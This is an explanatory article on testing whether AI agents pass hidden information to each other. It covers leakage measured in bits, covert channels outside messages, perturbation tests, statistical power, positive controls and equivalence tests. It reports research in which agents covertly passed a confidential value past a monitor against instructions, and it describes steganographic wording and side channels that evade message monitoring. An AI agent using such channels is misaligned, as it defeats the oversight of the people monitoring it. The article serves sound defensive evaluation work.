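# Demonstrating the absence of hidden information flow between AI agents

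## What hidden information flow is and what it would take to rule it out

Some software splits a job among several AI agents. One agent plans, another carries out the plan by calling tools or editing files, and the two coordinate by sending each other messages. The agents are usually large language models (LLMs), which are systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Hidden information flow occurs when one agent passes information to another that a person reading their messages does not see. Overseers want evidence that this isn't happening, but such evidence is hard to get because a check that finds nothing proves little unless it would have found a hidden flow if one existed.

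Agents conventionally communicate in text, but they can also use latent channels, which pass one model's internal vectors of numbers directly to the next (Zhang and Emu, 2026, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*). Text leaves out part of what the sending model computed, and builders of latent channels report better task results, often with less computation. But software can reliably parse and route text messages with a fixed structure, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such structure for messages between agents. Text logs are also readable by people, unlike logs of vectors.

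Being able to read agents' messages helps an overseer only if the channel is legible, meaning that a human reader and the receiving agent understand the messages the same way. Current agents can break this condition. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents passed a confidential value with 98.8% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, even though their instructions forbade it and a monitor screened every message.

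### Lampson's confinement problem

The question is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service program owned by someone else. The program can harm the customer by doing its job badly, which leaves wrong outputs as evidence. It can also pass the data to its owner, which generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem, as Lampson called it, is how to constrain a program so that it cannot transmit what it has read to anyone except its caller.

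Lampson's best-known example is the bill that the owner of the service has to receive, in which the program can encode the customer's data. Restricting the form of bills cuts the possible leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought reducing it to zero would take much more drastic measures. He sorted the possible leaks into storage that both sides can reach, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are effects never intended for communication, such as the load a program puts on a shared computer. The defender has to list and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

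*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) restates the problem for AI agents. It adds that a bound on the number of leaked bits does not necessarily bound the harm, because one well-chosen bit may cause most of it.

### A planner, an executor and one private bit

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) uses an example small enough to calculate by hand. In this version, with some details added here, a planner agent reads a record of a technical fault. One part of the record determines which of 16 routes the fault should take. Each route is a combination of fault type and severity. Another part holds administrative details that routing does not need, including one private bit, such as whether the affected customer has a legal dispute with the company. The planner sends a message naming a route to an executor agent, which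 sends the fault along that route. All 16 routes are equally likely, and the private bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the route.

The *private state* is what the planner knows but the executor should not learn, here the private bit. The *authorised content* is the part of the message that the task requires and that an overseer can read, here the name of the route. *Leakage* is the information, measured in bits, that the message carries about the private state beyond its authorised content.

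The message can also carry an extra symbol, 0 or 1, that plays no part in routing, such as a choice between two closing phrases with the same meaning. A coin-flipping planner picks the symbol at random, while a copying planner sets it equal to the private bit. Both planners name the correct route for every fault, and under both, each route comes with each symbol half the time. Pandey and colleagues show that the joint statistics of routes, messages and executor actions are the same for the two planners. Yet anyone who knows the convention can read the private bit from the copying planner's messages every time. The planners differ only in how private bits pair with symbols, so a measure of leakage has to measure that pairing.

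### Leakage in bits

Mutual information is such a measure: the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For the private state S and the message M (for the moment, just the extra symbol) the formula is

I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) · log₂ [ p(s, m) / ( p(s) · p(m) ) ]

Here p(s, m) is the probability that the private state has the value s and the message the value m at once, while p(s) and p(m) are the probabilities of each value taken separately. The sum Σ runs over all combinations, and the base-2 logarithm makes the result come out in bits. For one fair bit there are four combinations, with these probabilities:

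| Private bit | Coin-flipping planner: symbol 0 | Coin-flipping planner: symbol 1 | Copying planner: symbol 0 | Copying planner: symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

Under both planners, each bit value and each symbol has probability 1/2 on its own, so p(s) · p(m) is always 1/4. The coin-flipping planner has 1/4 in every cell, so each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the total is 0 bits. The copying planner has two empty cells, which contribute nothing, and two cells of 1/2, each with a ratio of 2 and a logarithm of 1, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 bit.

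The same number is also the uncertainty about the source before the message arrives minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards, an interpretation Claude Shannon gave in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon also warned against using the share of correct symbols as the measure. A received bit unrelated to the one sent still matches it half the time by chance, so counting matches would give half a bit per symbol when no information gets through. With one error in a hundred, a channel for fair bits carries 0.919 bits per symbol, not the 0.99 that counting matches would give. A symbol that matches the private bit 60% of the time carries only about 0.03 bits, not 0.6.

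Real messages also contain authorised content, and a fair measure should not count that as a leak. The full definition of leakage is therefore

I(S; M | A) = H(S | A) − H(S | M, A)

S is the private state, M is now the whole message as the executor receives it, and A is the authorised content. H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the private state for someone who knows only the authorised content, and H(S | M, A) is the uncertainty that remains once that person also has the whole message. For the copying planner, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0, so the message leaks 1 bit. For the coin-flipping planner, it stays at 1 bit, so the message leaks 0 bits. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) defines the leakage of an ordinary program in the same way, with the program's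 public input in place of A.

Conditioning on A excludes information that the authorised content already reveals. Suppose the company in the example instead reserves eight of the routes for customers with legal disputes and the other eight for everyone else. Naming the route now reveals the private bit, so I(S; M) is 1 bit. But I(S; M | A) is 0, because the authorised content already determines that bit. The executor can therefore learn the secret even when leakage in this sense is zero. The fix is to redesign the routes, because the task itself reveals the secret and checking the planner's wording will find nothing wrong.

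Conditioning on what an observer already knows can also raise the measured leak. *NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) gives a short program with a public input and a secret one. For one public input in four, the output consists of two bits of the secret; for the rest, it depends only on the public input. An observer who knows the public input can tell these cases apart and learns half a bit per run on average. Someone who sees only the output can't reliably tell them apart, and so learns less. An overseer who ignored what the executor already knows could understate a leak in the same way. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Millen connected mutual information with the secure flow of information in 1987, and Clark, Hunt and Malacaria later pointed out that an existing measure left out the history of public inputs.

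A remaining weakness of mutual information is that it is an average, which *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes as its essential problem. In Yasuoka and Terauchi's example, the password is one of four equally likely values, and a login program reveals only whether a guess is right. The program leaks 0.81 bits on average. A quarter of the time, the guess is right and the attacker learns both bits of the password. The rest of the time, the attacker only rules out one candidate, which is worth about 0.42 bits. Similarly, an average of 0.01 bits per message is compatible with a planner that reveals nothing in 99 messages and the entire private bit in the hundredth, provided that the executor can recognise that message.

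### Hidden content in the message and paths outside it

Hidden flow between agents can occur in two ways. First, the message may carry more than a human reader sees in it, as the copying planner's message does. This is hidden content, the counterpart of Lampson's bill, and I(S; M | A) measures it. Second, information may reach the executor by a path outside the message, as with Lampson's shared storage and covert channels. For agents, such paths could include a file both can open, a common memory, a tool's output, or the time a message arrives. I(S; M | A) can be exactly zero while the private bit reaches the executor by one of these paths.

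A program can leak information through paths outside its official output, even when that output looks almost harmless. Blackwell and colleagues describe a naive password checker that compares characters one by one and stops at the first mismatch. Its yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but its running time grows with the number of correct initial characters. An attacker who can measure that time needs at most 234 guesses to find a nine-letter password, while guessing whole passwords could take 26⁹ guesses, more than five trillion.

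These channels need different remedies. Rewriting every message can remove content hidden in the wording, but agents could still pass information through a shared file. Closing that file would not remove anything hidden in the messages.

To cover both, let V stand for everything the executor can observe, including the message. Ruling out hidden information flow then means showing that I(S; V | A) is zero, or at least below some stated number of bits. For ordinary deterministic programs, zero leakage is equivalent to non-interference, which means that changing the secret while holding the public input fixed never changes what the observer sees. But someone has to list everything in V, and Lampson's doubt about complete lists applies fully to this one.

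Even with the list, verification is difficult. Yasuoka and Terauchi prove that deciding whether a program leaks more than a given number of bits is computationally hard even for very simple programs without loops, and, on standard assumptions, harder than deciding whether they leak at all. LLM agents are harder still to verify because, as Schroeder de Witt argues, learnt agents generally have no complete specification to analyse. Lampson proposed taking the choice away from the program (the customer works out the bill, and the owner accepts or rejects it) or, as a less demanding option, tolerating some leakage and bounding the capacity of the channel.

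### What it means when nothing changes

Another approach is *message perturbation*, in which the tester removes, rewords or replaces a message and checks whether the receiver's behaviour changes. Often it doesn't, and how to interpret that null result depends on which of these changes the tester made.

A tester can reword a message without changing its meaning, for example by keeping the name of the route but replacing the closing phrase. If the executor then behaves as before, the behaviour the tester observed did not depend on the phrasing, which is evidence against hidden content in the wording.

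With deletion, by contrast, unchanged performance is cause for concern, though a developer might offer it as reassurance. An executor that depends on the message has to guess among 16 routes once the message is gone, and will be right about 6% of the time. If it keeps choosing the correct route, either it can work out the route from its own inputs or the route reached it through another channel. In both cases the executor does not depend on the readable messages, and reading them will not reveal how it makes its decisions.

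| Actual situation | Reword, keeping the meaning | Delete the message |
|---|---|---|
| The message carries the route and nothing else passes | No change | Routing fails |
| The wording also carries the private bit, and the executor acts on it | Behaviour tied to the bit changes | Routing fails; behaviour tied to the bit changes |
| The wording carries the private bit, but the executor does not act on it during the test | No change | Routing fails |
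| The private bit arrives by a path outside the message | No change | Routing fails; behaviour tied to the bit persists |
| The executor obtains the route without the message | No change | No change |

If a channel is legible, rewording its messages should change nothing, and deleting them should cause a clear failure. Finding this pattern is useful, but it would also appear if a planner leaked a full bit to an executor that was not yet using it. Zhang and Emu distinguish what a message encodes about its sender from whether the receiver's behaviour responds to the message. Perturbations mostly test the receiver's response, so they can miss leakage, which is about what the message encodes.

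The result in the last row of the table could have a harmless explanation or a worrying one, and the choice of task can help tell them apart. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) divides its tasks into those that the receiving agent can complete safely with local information and those that need information from the agent upstream. Success without the message is unsurprising on the first kind of task, but on the second it suggests that information reached the receiver through an unlisted path.

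An unchanged result after deletion also doesn't prove that the receiver ignores its messages. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports an experiment with five receiving models on five benchmarks. The task and the receiver's evidence stayed the same, but the receiver got either no message, the original message, or one with the opposite conclusion. When a receiver would have answered correctly with no message, an incorrect message changed the answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the harmful cases that the researchers audited, the receiver had copied the wrong answer from the message. If the messages on those questions had been correct, deleting them would not have changed the answers, and a tester might have concluded that the receivers ignored them.

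Every entry in the table also assumes a test that could have detected a change. With too few trials or a crude measure of behaviour, "no change" can turn up in any row. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size, if the effect exists. Without a figure for power, readers cannot use a null result to distinguish one row from another.

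## Why finding no effect proves little without statistical power

Suppose a tester wants to check whether the phrasing of a planner's messages affects the executor. The tester rewords the messages without changing their meaning, then runs 50 episodes (complete runs of a task) with the original messages and 50 with the reworded ones. The executor succeeds in 40 of the original episodes (80%) and 39 of the reworded ones (78%). A standard test finds no significant difference, so a developer might conclude that the executor uses nothing in the phrasing.

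The data don't support that conclusion. Success rates from 50 episodes vary a lot by chance, and the standard error of the difference, which measures that variation, is about 8 points. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, runs from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about 14. Rewording may therefore have had no effect, or it may have destroyed a signal that raised the success rate by about 18 points.

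In 1995, the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland published an article titled "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". According to *Replication of null results*, the phrase has become a mantra in medical statistics, yet many researchers still take a non-significant result as a sign that there is no effect. Conventional significance tests can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it (Halsey, 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*).

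### Significance level, power and minimum detectable effect

The *significance level* is the probability of finding an effect when none exists. Testers usually set it at 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect, and it depends on the size of that effect. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

If rewording lowered the true success rate from 80% to 75%, a test with 50 episodes in each arm would have only about 9% power to detect the drop. Its minimum detectable effect is about 25 points, so it could reliably detect a drop only if success fell to roughly 55% or lower.

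These numbers determine how much a null result should reassure an overseer. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level returns a null 95% of the time. With 9% power, it also returns a null 91% of the time when the 5-point drop is real. An overseer who initially considered no effect and a 5-point drop equally likely would lower the probability of a drop only from 50% to 49%. With 80% power, a real drop produces a null only 20% of the time, and the same overseer would lower that probability to about 17%.

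### How many episodes a test needs

The required number of episodes follows from the definitions. Let p₁ be the true success rate with the original messages, p₂ the rate with the reworded ones, δ = p₁ − p₂ the difference, and n the number of episodes in each arm. The standard error of the observed difference is

SE = √( [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / n )

A two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a change in either direction, reports an effect when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ, the observed differences from repeated experiments form a bell curve around δ, and 80% of that curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% power, the test's threshold has to sit at that point, which means that

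δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · SE

Substituting the standard error and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / δ²

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives a formula for comparing two language models in the same way. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the terms in brackets are 0.16 and 0.1875, and δ² is 0.0025. The formula then gives about 1,100 episodes per arm, 22 times as many as the tester ran.

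Before running anything, the tester should set δ to the smallest effect that would matter. The effect seen in a pilot is a poor basis for δ because it doesn't show how small a leak could still do harm. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models that edit R code, based its sample size on a pilot in which 59.5% of edits were correct under one condition and 78.6% under the other. The calculation gave 92 observations per arm, which is enough to detect a 19-point gap, but detecting a 5-point gap would take more than ten times as many.

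A similar formula applies to a *decoder*, which is any procedure that guesses the private state from a message. If the private state is a fair bit, guessing without the message succeeds half the time, and the *decoder advantage* a is how far the decoder's success rate exceeds that. The tester only wants to know whether the decoder beats chance, so a one-sided test is enough and 1.645 replaces 1.96. The chance rate is known exactly, so there is no need for a comparison arm. The variance of each guess is about 1/4, which gives

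n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² · 0.25 / a² ≈ 1.55 / a²

| Decoder advantage | Success rate | Trials for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | about 155 |
| 0.05 | 55% | about 620 |
| 0.01 | 51% | about 15,500 |

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it equally clearly, and dividing it by ten multiplies the number by a hundred, because the chance error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. For example, Singh (2026) reports in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that showing a compressed model and its original agree to within 2 points on the MMLU benchmark typically takes 2,164 questions, while showing agreement to within 1 point takes 8,656.

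### Pairing episodes and testing many rewordings

Testers can reduce these numbers by running each task twice, once with the original messages and once with the reworded ones, and comparing the outcomes task by task. A task's difficulty then affects both runs and mostly cancels out. The number of tasks needed depends on how often the two runs of a task end differently. If that happens for 10% of tasks, about 310 tasks (620 episodes) give 80% power to detect the 5-point drop, while two separate arms would need 2,200 episodes. Across the 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected, pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of about four.

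Pairing can also reveal changes that don't show up in the success rate. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on the same 1,000 maths problems and found their scores only 0.58 points apart. Yet one version alone was right on 9.1% of the problems, and the other alone on 8.5%. Rewording could similarly change the outcome of many episodes but barely change the success rate. Agents' outputs also vary at random, so the tester needs to know how often two runs with the *same* message end differently before attributing a difference to the wording.

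Trying many perturbations means each test needs more episodes. If a tester tries 20 rewordings at the 5% level, one will raise a false alarm on average even when wording never matters. The simplest correction is to test each rewording at 0.25%. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 3.02, and the number of episodes needed to detect the 5-point drop rises from 1,100 to about 2,100 per arm. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing language models that offers corrections requiring fewer episodes. The library applies them to every pair of models, so a user cannot correct only for the comparisons that end up in a report.

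### Why repeated runs of one task count for less

All these figures count independent samples, and repeated runs of one task are not independent. If an executor handles a task well once, it will probably do so again, so the tenth run adds less information than a run of a new task would. A measure called the intraclass correlation, ρ, expresses how alike the runs of one task are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 when they always end the same way. With m runs of each task, n episodes are worth only

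n / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

independent ones. Suppose the tester reaches 1,100 episodes by running 22 tasks 50 times each, and ρ is 0.2. The divisor is 10.8, so the 1,100 episodes are worth about 100. More repeats would barely help, since even an unlimited number of runs of those 22 tasks would be worth only 110 independent episodes.

When a study tests each item many times, even a small correlation between the repeats can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how accumulated messages affect the judgements of language models, had 8,387 observations on 63 items. The correlation within items was only 0.066, yet the observations were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. Miller found a similar loss on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping of questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error, which is equivalent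 to losing almost nine-tenths of the questions.

Repeats average out the randomness within each task. In a 198-question example from Miller, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But his formula implies that no number of repeats could bring it below about 6.6 points, because the differences between questions remain. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* had only 36 tasks and acknowledges that more tasks, not more repeats, would have raised its power. For one model, changing the wording shifted correctness by 27.6 points, but the minimum detectable effect for that comparison was 34.9, so the paper treats an effect of that size as neither shown nor ruled out.

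A tester who cares only about the 22 tasks can treat the runs on them as independent, but an overseer usually wants to know how the agents will behave on tasks they have not yet seen.

### Why power calculated afterwards adds nothing

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the power their test would have had if the true effect equalled the one they observed. In the opening example, a true difference of 2 points would give a power of about 6%. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that this "observed power" adds no information because it depends entirely on the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no true effect. In a simple one-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power. Observed power therefore can't be high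 when the result is null, so a researcher can't offer it as evidence of absence.

Hoenig and Heisey also point out a contradiction in treating a non-significant result with high calculated power as support for "no effect." If two experiments of the same size observe the same non-significant drop, the one with less random variation provides stronger evidence of a real effect, because the drop stands out more clearly from the noise. But that experiment also has higher calculated power, so by this reasoning it would provide stronger support for no effect.

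The same objection applies to treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect. In one of Hoenig and Heisey's examples, an experiment estimates an effect of 2, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The data are compatible with a true effect of 4, since it lies inside the interval, even though the test had about 97% power to detect an effect that large and its nonsignificant result seems to rule it out.

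The opening test's 9% power explains why its null result is weak evidence of absence, but even high power would not have made it proof. The odds calculated earlier use only whether the test found a significant effect, while the confidence interval uses more of the data. To argue for absence, a tester has to compare that interval with an equivalence margin, the largest effect that would still count as negligible. *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey*, a 2016 blog post on Replication Index, defends observed power, which is power calculated from the observed effect, but agrees that it is often uninformative for a single test.

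The minimum detectable effect is still worth reporting as a warning about small tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies what happens when a newer model replaces an older one as a grader of research proposals. For each null result, it reports the minimum detectable effect as 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An exploratory analysis had found an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, and a replication on 33 proposals found none. The replication's minimum detectable effect was 0.59, almost three times the original effect. The paper calls this result null in the main text and, more accurately, inconclusive in an appendix.

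### Positive controls and assay sensitivity

A power calculation assumes that the test works as planned, so it cannot reveal that a logging fault has removed the wording under study, or that the chosen measure of behaviour never registers the relevant change. To catch such failures, testers need a *positive control*, a planted effect of known size that the test must find before its null results count as evidence.

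Drug trials have long faced this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines *assay sensitivity* as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. When a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have shown that it does. Adding a third group that takes a drug already known to work helps tell these explanations apart. Likewise, a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a side effect should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it.

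Heart-safety trials have to show that they could have detected an effect before a negative result counts. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat's electrical cycle, which can lead to dangerous rhythms. *The thorough QT/QTc study* (Darpo, 2010) describes a standard trial with a placebo, a positive control and enough power to exclude a lengthening of more than 10 milliseconds. Under *E14 Questions and Answers* (2012) from ICH, the international body that harmonises drug regulation, a negative result is acceptable only if the trial has established assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real effect. The usual control is the antibiotic moxifloxacin, and the trial must be able to detect an average lengthening of about 5 milliseconds, according to *TQT Study Assay Sensitivity* in Applied Clinical Trials.

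A leak test can use the same three groups. The tester runs the agents under test, a coin-flipping planner as the placebo, and a planner with a planted leak as the positive control. The leaking planner sets its extra symbol equal to the private bit in 10% of messages and picks the symbol at random in the rest. A decoder that reads the symbol is then right 55% of the time, an advantage of 0.05 over guessing. With 620 trials, a one-sided 5% test reports a leak if at least 331 guesses are correct. The planted leak produces 341 correct guesses on average and reaches the threshold about 80% of the time, so even a sound test would miss it about one time in five. Raising the detection rate to 95% takes about 1,080 trials.

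The planted leak should be about as small as the smallest leak that matters. If the control planner copied the private bit into every message, five correct guesses in a row would be statistically significant, since chance produces that only 3% of the time. Passing such an easy control would not show that the test can detect a leak with an advantage of 0.05. Controls can also reveal limitations that more data will not fix. For example, a behavioural test cannot detect leaks that the executor never acts on.

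Controls are especially important when the tester hopes to find nothing. The FDA guidance notes that careless work tends to hide differences between treatments. This hurts a company that wants to show that its drug beats a placebo, but it can help one that wants to show no difference. A developer testing for leaks also hopes to find no difference, and mislabelled outcomes or tasks so easy that every episode succeeds make that result more likely. It is sensible to borrow blinding from drug trials and keep the analyst from knowing which logs contain the planted leak.

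Passing a control once does not show that later tests will be sensitive. The FDA guidance limits past evidence of sensitivity to trials of a specific design, and for AI agents a model update can be enough to change the design. When Zhang and Yang replaced one version of a Mistral model with the next, the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written reasons were still specific to each proposal. A leak test that used that model to rate changes in behaviour could find no effect regardless of what the agents did. Testers therefore need to rerun the control whenever any model in the test changes.

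Even a fresh control shows only that the test can detect leaks like the planted one. A decoder that reads a planted closing phrase may miss information carried by the order of items in a list or by a pattern spread over several messages. Planting several kinds of leak widens the range that the test can be said to cover, but the agents may use a different kind, and no control can show what an untried decoder would have found.

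## Equivalence tests and upper confidence bounds

An ordinary significance test assumes that rewording has no effect and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it. A small or noisy experiment therefore usually leaves the assumption in place. An equivalence test assumes instead that the effect is at least as large as the equivalence margin. The developer can claim a smaller effect only if the data rule out effects that large, which a small or noisy experiment usually can't do. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend equivalence tests for interpreting non-significant results.

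Reversing the burden of proof protects against random noise but not against a broken test. If a logging fault sends the executor the original messages in both arms, the success rates will agree closely, and with enough episodes the equivalence test will pass. Testers still need a positive control.

### The two one-sided tests procedure

The standard equivalence test is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST. It comes from drug research, where companies have to show that two formulations of a drug deliver the same average amount to the bloodstream. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, compared it with the method then in use, which by Schuirmann's account usually tested for a difference at the 5% level and required an estimated power of 80%. Hoenig and Heisey later criticised this kind of reasoning. US and European regulators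 now accept two formulations as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average blood levels lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, brought the procedure to psychologists in a primer with a spreadsheet and software.

For a rewording experiment, let d be the observed fall in the success rate, SE its standard error and m the margin. The tester then takes four steps:

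1. Fix m before seeing the data.
2. Test the assumption that the true rate falls by m or more. Reject it if (m − d) / SE is above 1.645.
3. Test the assumption that the true rate rises by m or more. Reject it if (m + d) / SE is above 1.645.
4. Conclude that the true change is smaller than m only if both tests reject.

Each test runs at the 5% level, and 1.645 is the point that cuts off 5% of a bell curve on one side.

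In the earlier example, the success rate fell from 80% to 78% with 50 episodes per arm, and the standard error was 8.1 points. With a margin of 5 points, step 2 gives 3 / 8.1 = 0.37 and step 3 gives 7 / 8.1 = 0.86. Both are well below 1.645, so the experiment doesn't show equivalence.

A confidence interval gives the same answer. Rearranging the two conditions gives

d − 1.645 · SE > −m  and  d + 1.645 · SE < m

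The left-hand sides are the two ends of the 90% confidence interval, so TOST passes exactly when that interval lies inside the margin. In the example, the interval runs from a rise of about 11 points to a fall of about 15, which extends far beyond the ±5 margin in both directions.

A 90% interval gives the test a 5% error rate. If the true fall is 5 points or more, the test passes wrongly only when the whole interval lies below the true fall, which happens at most 5% of the time. The same holds for a true rise of 5 points or more. The true change can't be both a fall and a rise, so the two error rates don't sum to 10%.

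With 50 episodes per arm, the tester had almost no chance of passing. The interval extends 13 points on either side of the estimate, so it would not have fitted inside ±5 points even if both arms had scored 80%. At that success rate, the test needs about 350 episodes per arm to pass when the scores are equal.

### How many episodes an equivalence test needs

Suppose that rewording truly has no effect. The observed difference then varies around zero, and TOST passes when that difference is smaller than m − 1.645 · SE in either direction. The probability of passing is

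power = 2 · Φ(m / SE − 1.645) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For 80% power, Φ has to equal 0.9, because chance can push the result out at either end and each end may take only 10%. The value of x that gives 0.9 is 1.28, so m has to equal (1.645 + 1.28) · SE. For two separate arms with success rates p₁ and p₂, this gives

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / m²

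With both rates at 80% and a margin of 5 points, n is about 1,100 episodes per arm. Detecting a 5-point drop took about the same number, partly by coincidence. The multiplier is larger here, but the variance is smaller because neither rate has fallen to 75%.

When the tester runs each task with both versions of the message, the variance depends on p_d, the share of tasks whose two runs end differently:

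n = (1.645 + 1.28)² · p_d / m²

If 10% of tasks end differently after rewording, about 340 pairs are enough, or 680 episodes instead of 2,200. With 343 tasks, about 34 would end differently. The test passes if 20 of those tasks succeed only with the original wording and 14 succeed only with the new wording, and it fails if the split is 21 to 13.

These numbers apply when the true effect is exactly zero. If rewording causes a 2-point drop, the test has to distinguish that from a 5-point drop, and two separate arms need about 2,300 episodes each. If rewording causes the full 5-point drop, the test should pass no more than 5% of the time, however many episodes the tester runs.

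The formulas also rely on the normal approximation, which can fail in small samples. Drug equivalence trials typically have fewer than 60 subjects, so *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies* (Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud, 2014) calculates power exactly. According to *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, Goertzen and Cribbie found that the actual error rates of TOST for correlations differ from the stated ones when samples and margins are small. A tester who correlates some feature of the messages with a private number should first check the error rate by simulation.

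### What an audit of compressed models found

Developers compress a language model by storing its numbers less precisely or removing some of them, and they often release the result with a claim of negligible loss. This is a claim of equivalence. In August 2026, Singh audited 17 such claims from method papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and excluded one that didn't meet the inclusion rule. None of the other 16 had a margin fixed in advance. Ten were stated only in words such as "negligible". Six included a number, but it was always an evaluation result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. No source released question-by-question answers for the tasks behind its claim, so nobody outside could run a paired test. Singh does not call any of the claims false, only unsupported by a stated standard.

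To show what support would take, Singh calculated how many questions a paired equivalence test needs on common benchmarks. The formula is

n = [ (1.645 + 0.84) · √p_d / m ]²

with p_d taken from past comparisons of compressed models and their originals. Singh states that it gives 80% power when the true difference is zero. It doesn't, because it uses 0.84 where the derivation above requires 1.28. Putting 0.84 into the power equation gives 2 · 0.8 − 1, or 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more questions.

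| Benchmark | Questions on which the two models typically differ | Printed requirement, ±2 points | Requirement for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |

The corrected MMLU requirement is about 12,000 questions at a margin of ±1 point and about 1,330 at ±3 points. The correction also reverses Singh's remark that detecting a difference takes more questions than showing equivalence at the same margin. Detecting a 2-point difference on MMLU with a two-sided test takes about 2,700 questions, which is more than Singh's figure of 2,164 for equivalence at ±2 points but fewer than the corrected figure of 3,000.

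The error doesn't change which benchmarks need more questions. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many questions, because the compressed model and its original disagree on fewer of them. Someone testing agents likewise can't infer the required sample size from how hard the tasks look, and needs a pilot study to measure how often paired runs end differently.

Correcting the requirement changes one of the audit's verdicts. Of the 11 claims Singh could assess numerically, only the one in the paper that introduced GPTQ, a compression method, had too few test items for a 2-point margin. It had 1,838, and the printed requirement was 2,010. No source had reported its disagreement rate, so Singh estimated a range from similar models. At the lower quartile of that range, the requirement fell to 1,364 and the paper passed. The corrected requirements are about 2,780 and 1,890,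 so the paper now falls short of both. The other ten evaluations could detect differences of half the margin or less, so they remain comfortably above the corrected requirement at typical disagreement rates.

Singh also ran an ordinary test and an equivalence test on 1,707 comparisons from public records. Adding together the older and newer models, which Singh reports separately, gives these totals:

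| | Equivalent within 2 points | Equivalence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Difference detected | 11 | 379 |
| No difference detected | 110 | 1,207 |

About 71% of the comparisons are in the bottom right, where the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. A developer who used only ordinary tests could have reported "no significant difference" for all 1,317 comparisons in the bottom row, though only 110 of them support a claim of equivalence. The 11 comparisons in the top left show that a real difference can be smaller than the margin.

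An equivalence result covers only the quantity the tester compared, and opposite changes can cancel out in an overall success rate. Suppose an executor infers the private bit from the wording, and handles customers with legal disputes worse and everyone else better. Rewording would remove both effects and might leave the overall success rate unchanged. To detect this, the tester has to compare success rates separately for each value of the private bit, and each group needs a full sample.

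### Why leakage needs only an upper bound

A tester who rewords messages has to check for changes in both directions, since removing a hidden signal could make the executor more or less successful. When leakage is measured as mutual information, which can't be negative, the tester only has to check whether it is too large. The tester can therefore drop one of TOST's two tests and calculate an *upper confidence bound*, a value that is at least as large as the true quantity in, say, 95% of repeated experiments. If the bound is below the margin, the test passes.

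Researchers use one-sided versions elsewhere for a similar reason. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* reports an attempt to replicate an effect of weak electrical brain stimulation. The earlier study had found a negative correlation, so the researchers tested only whether they could rule out one of a stated size.

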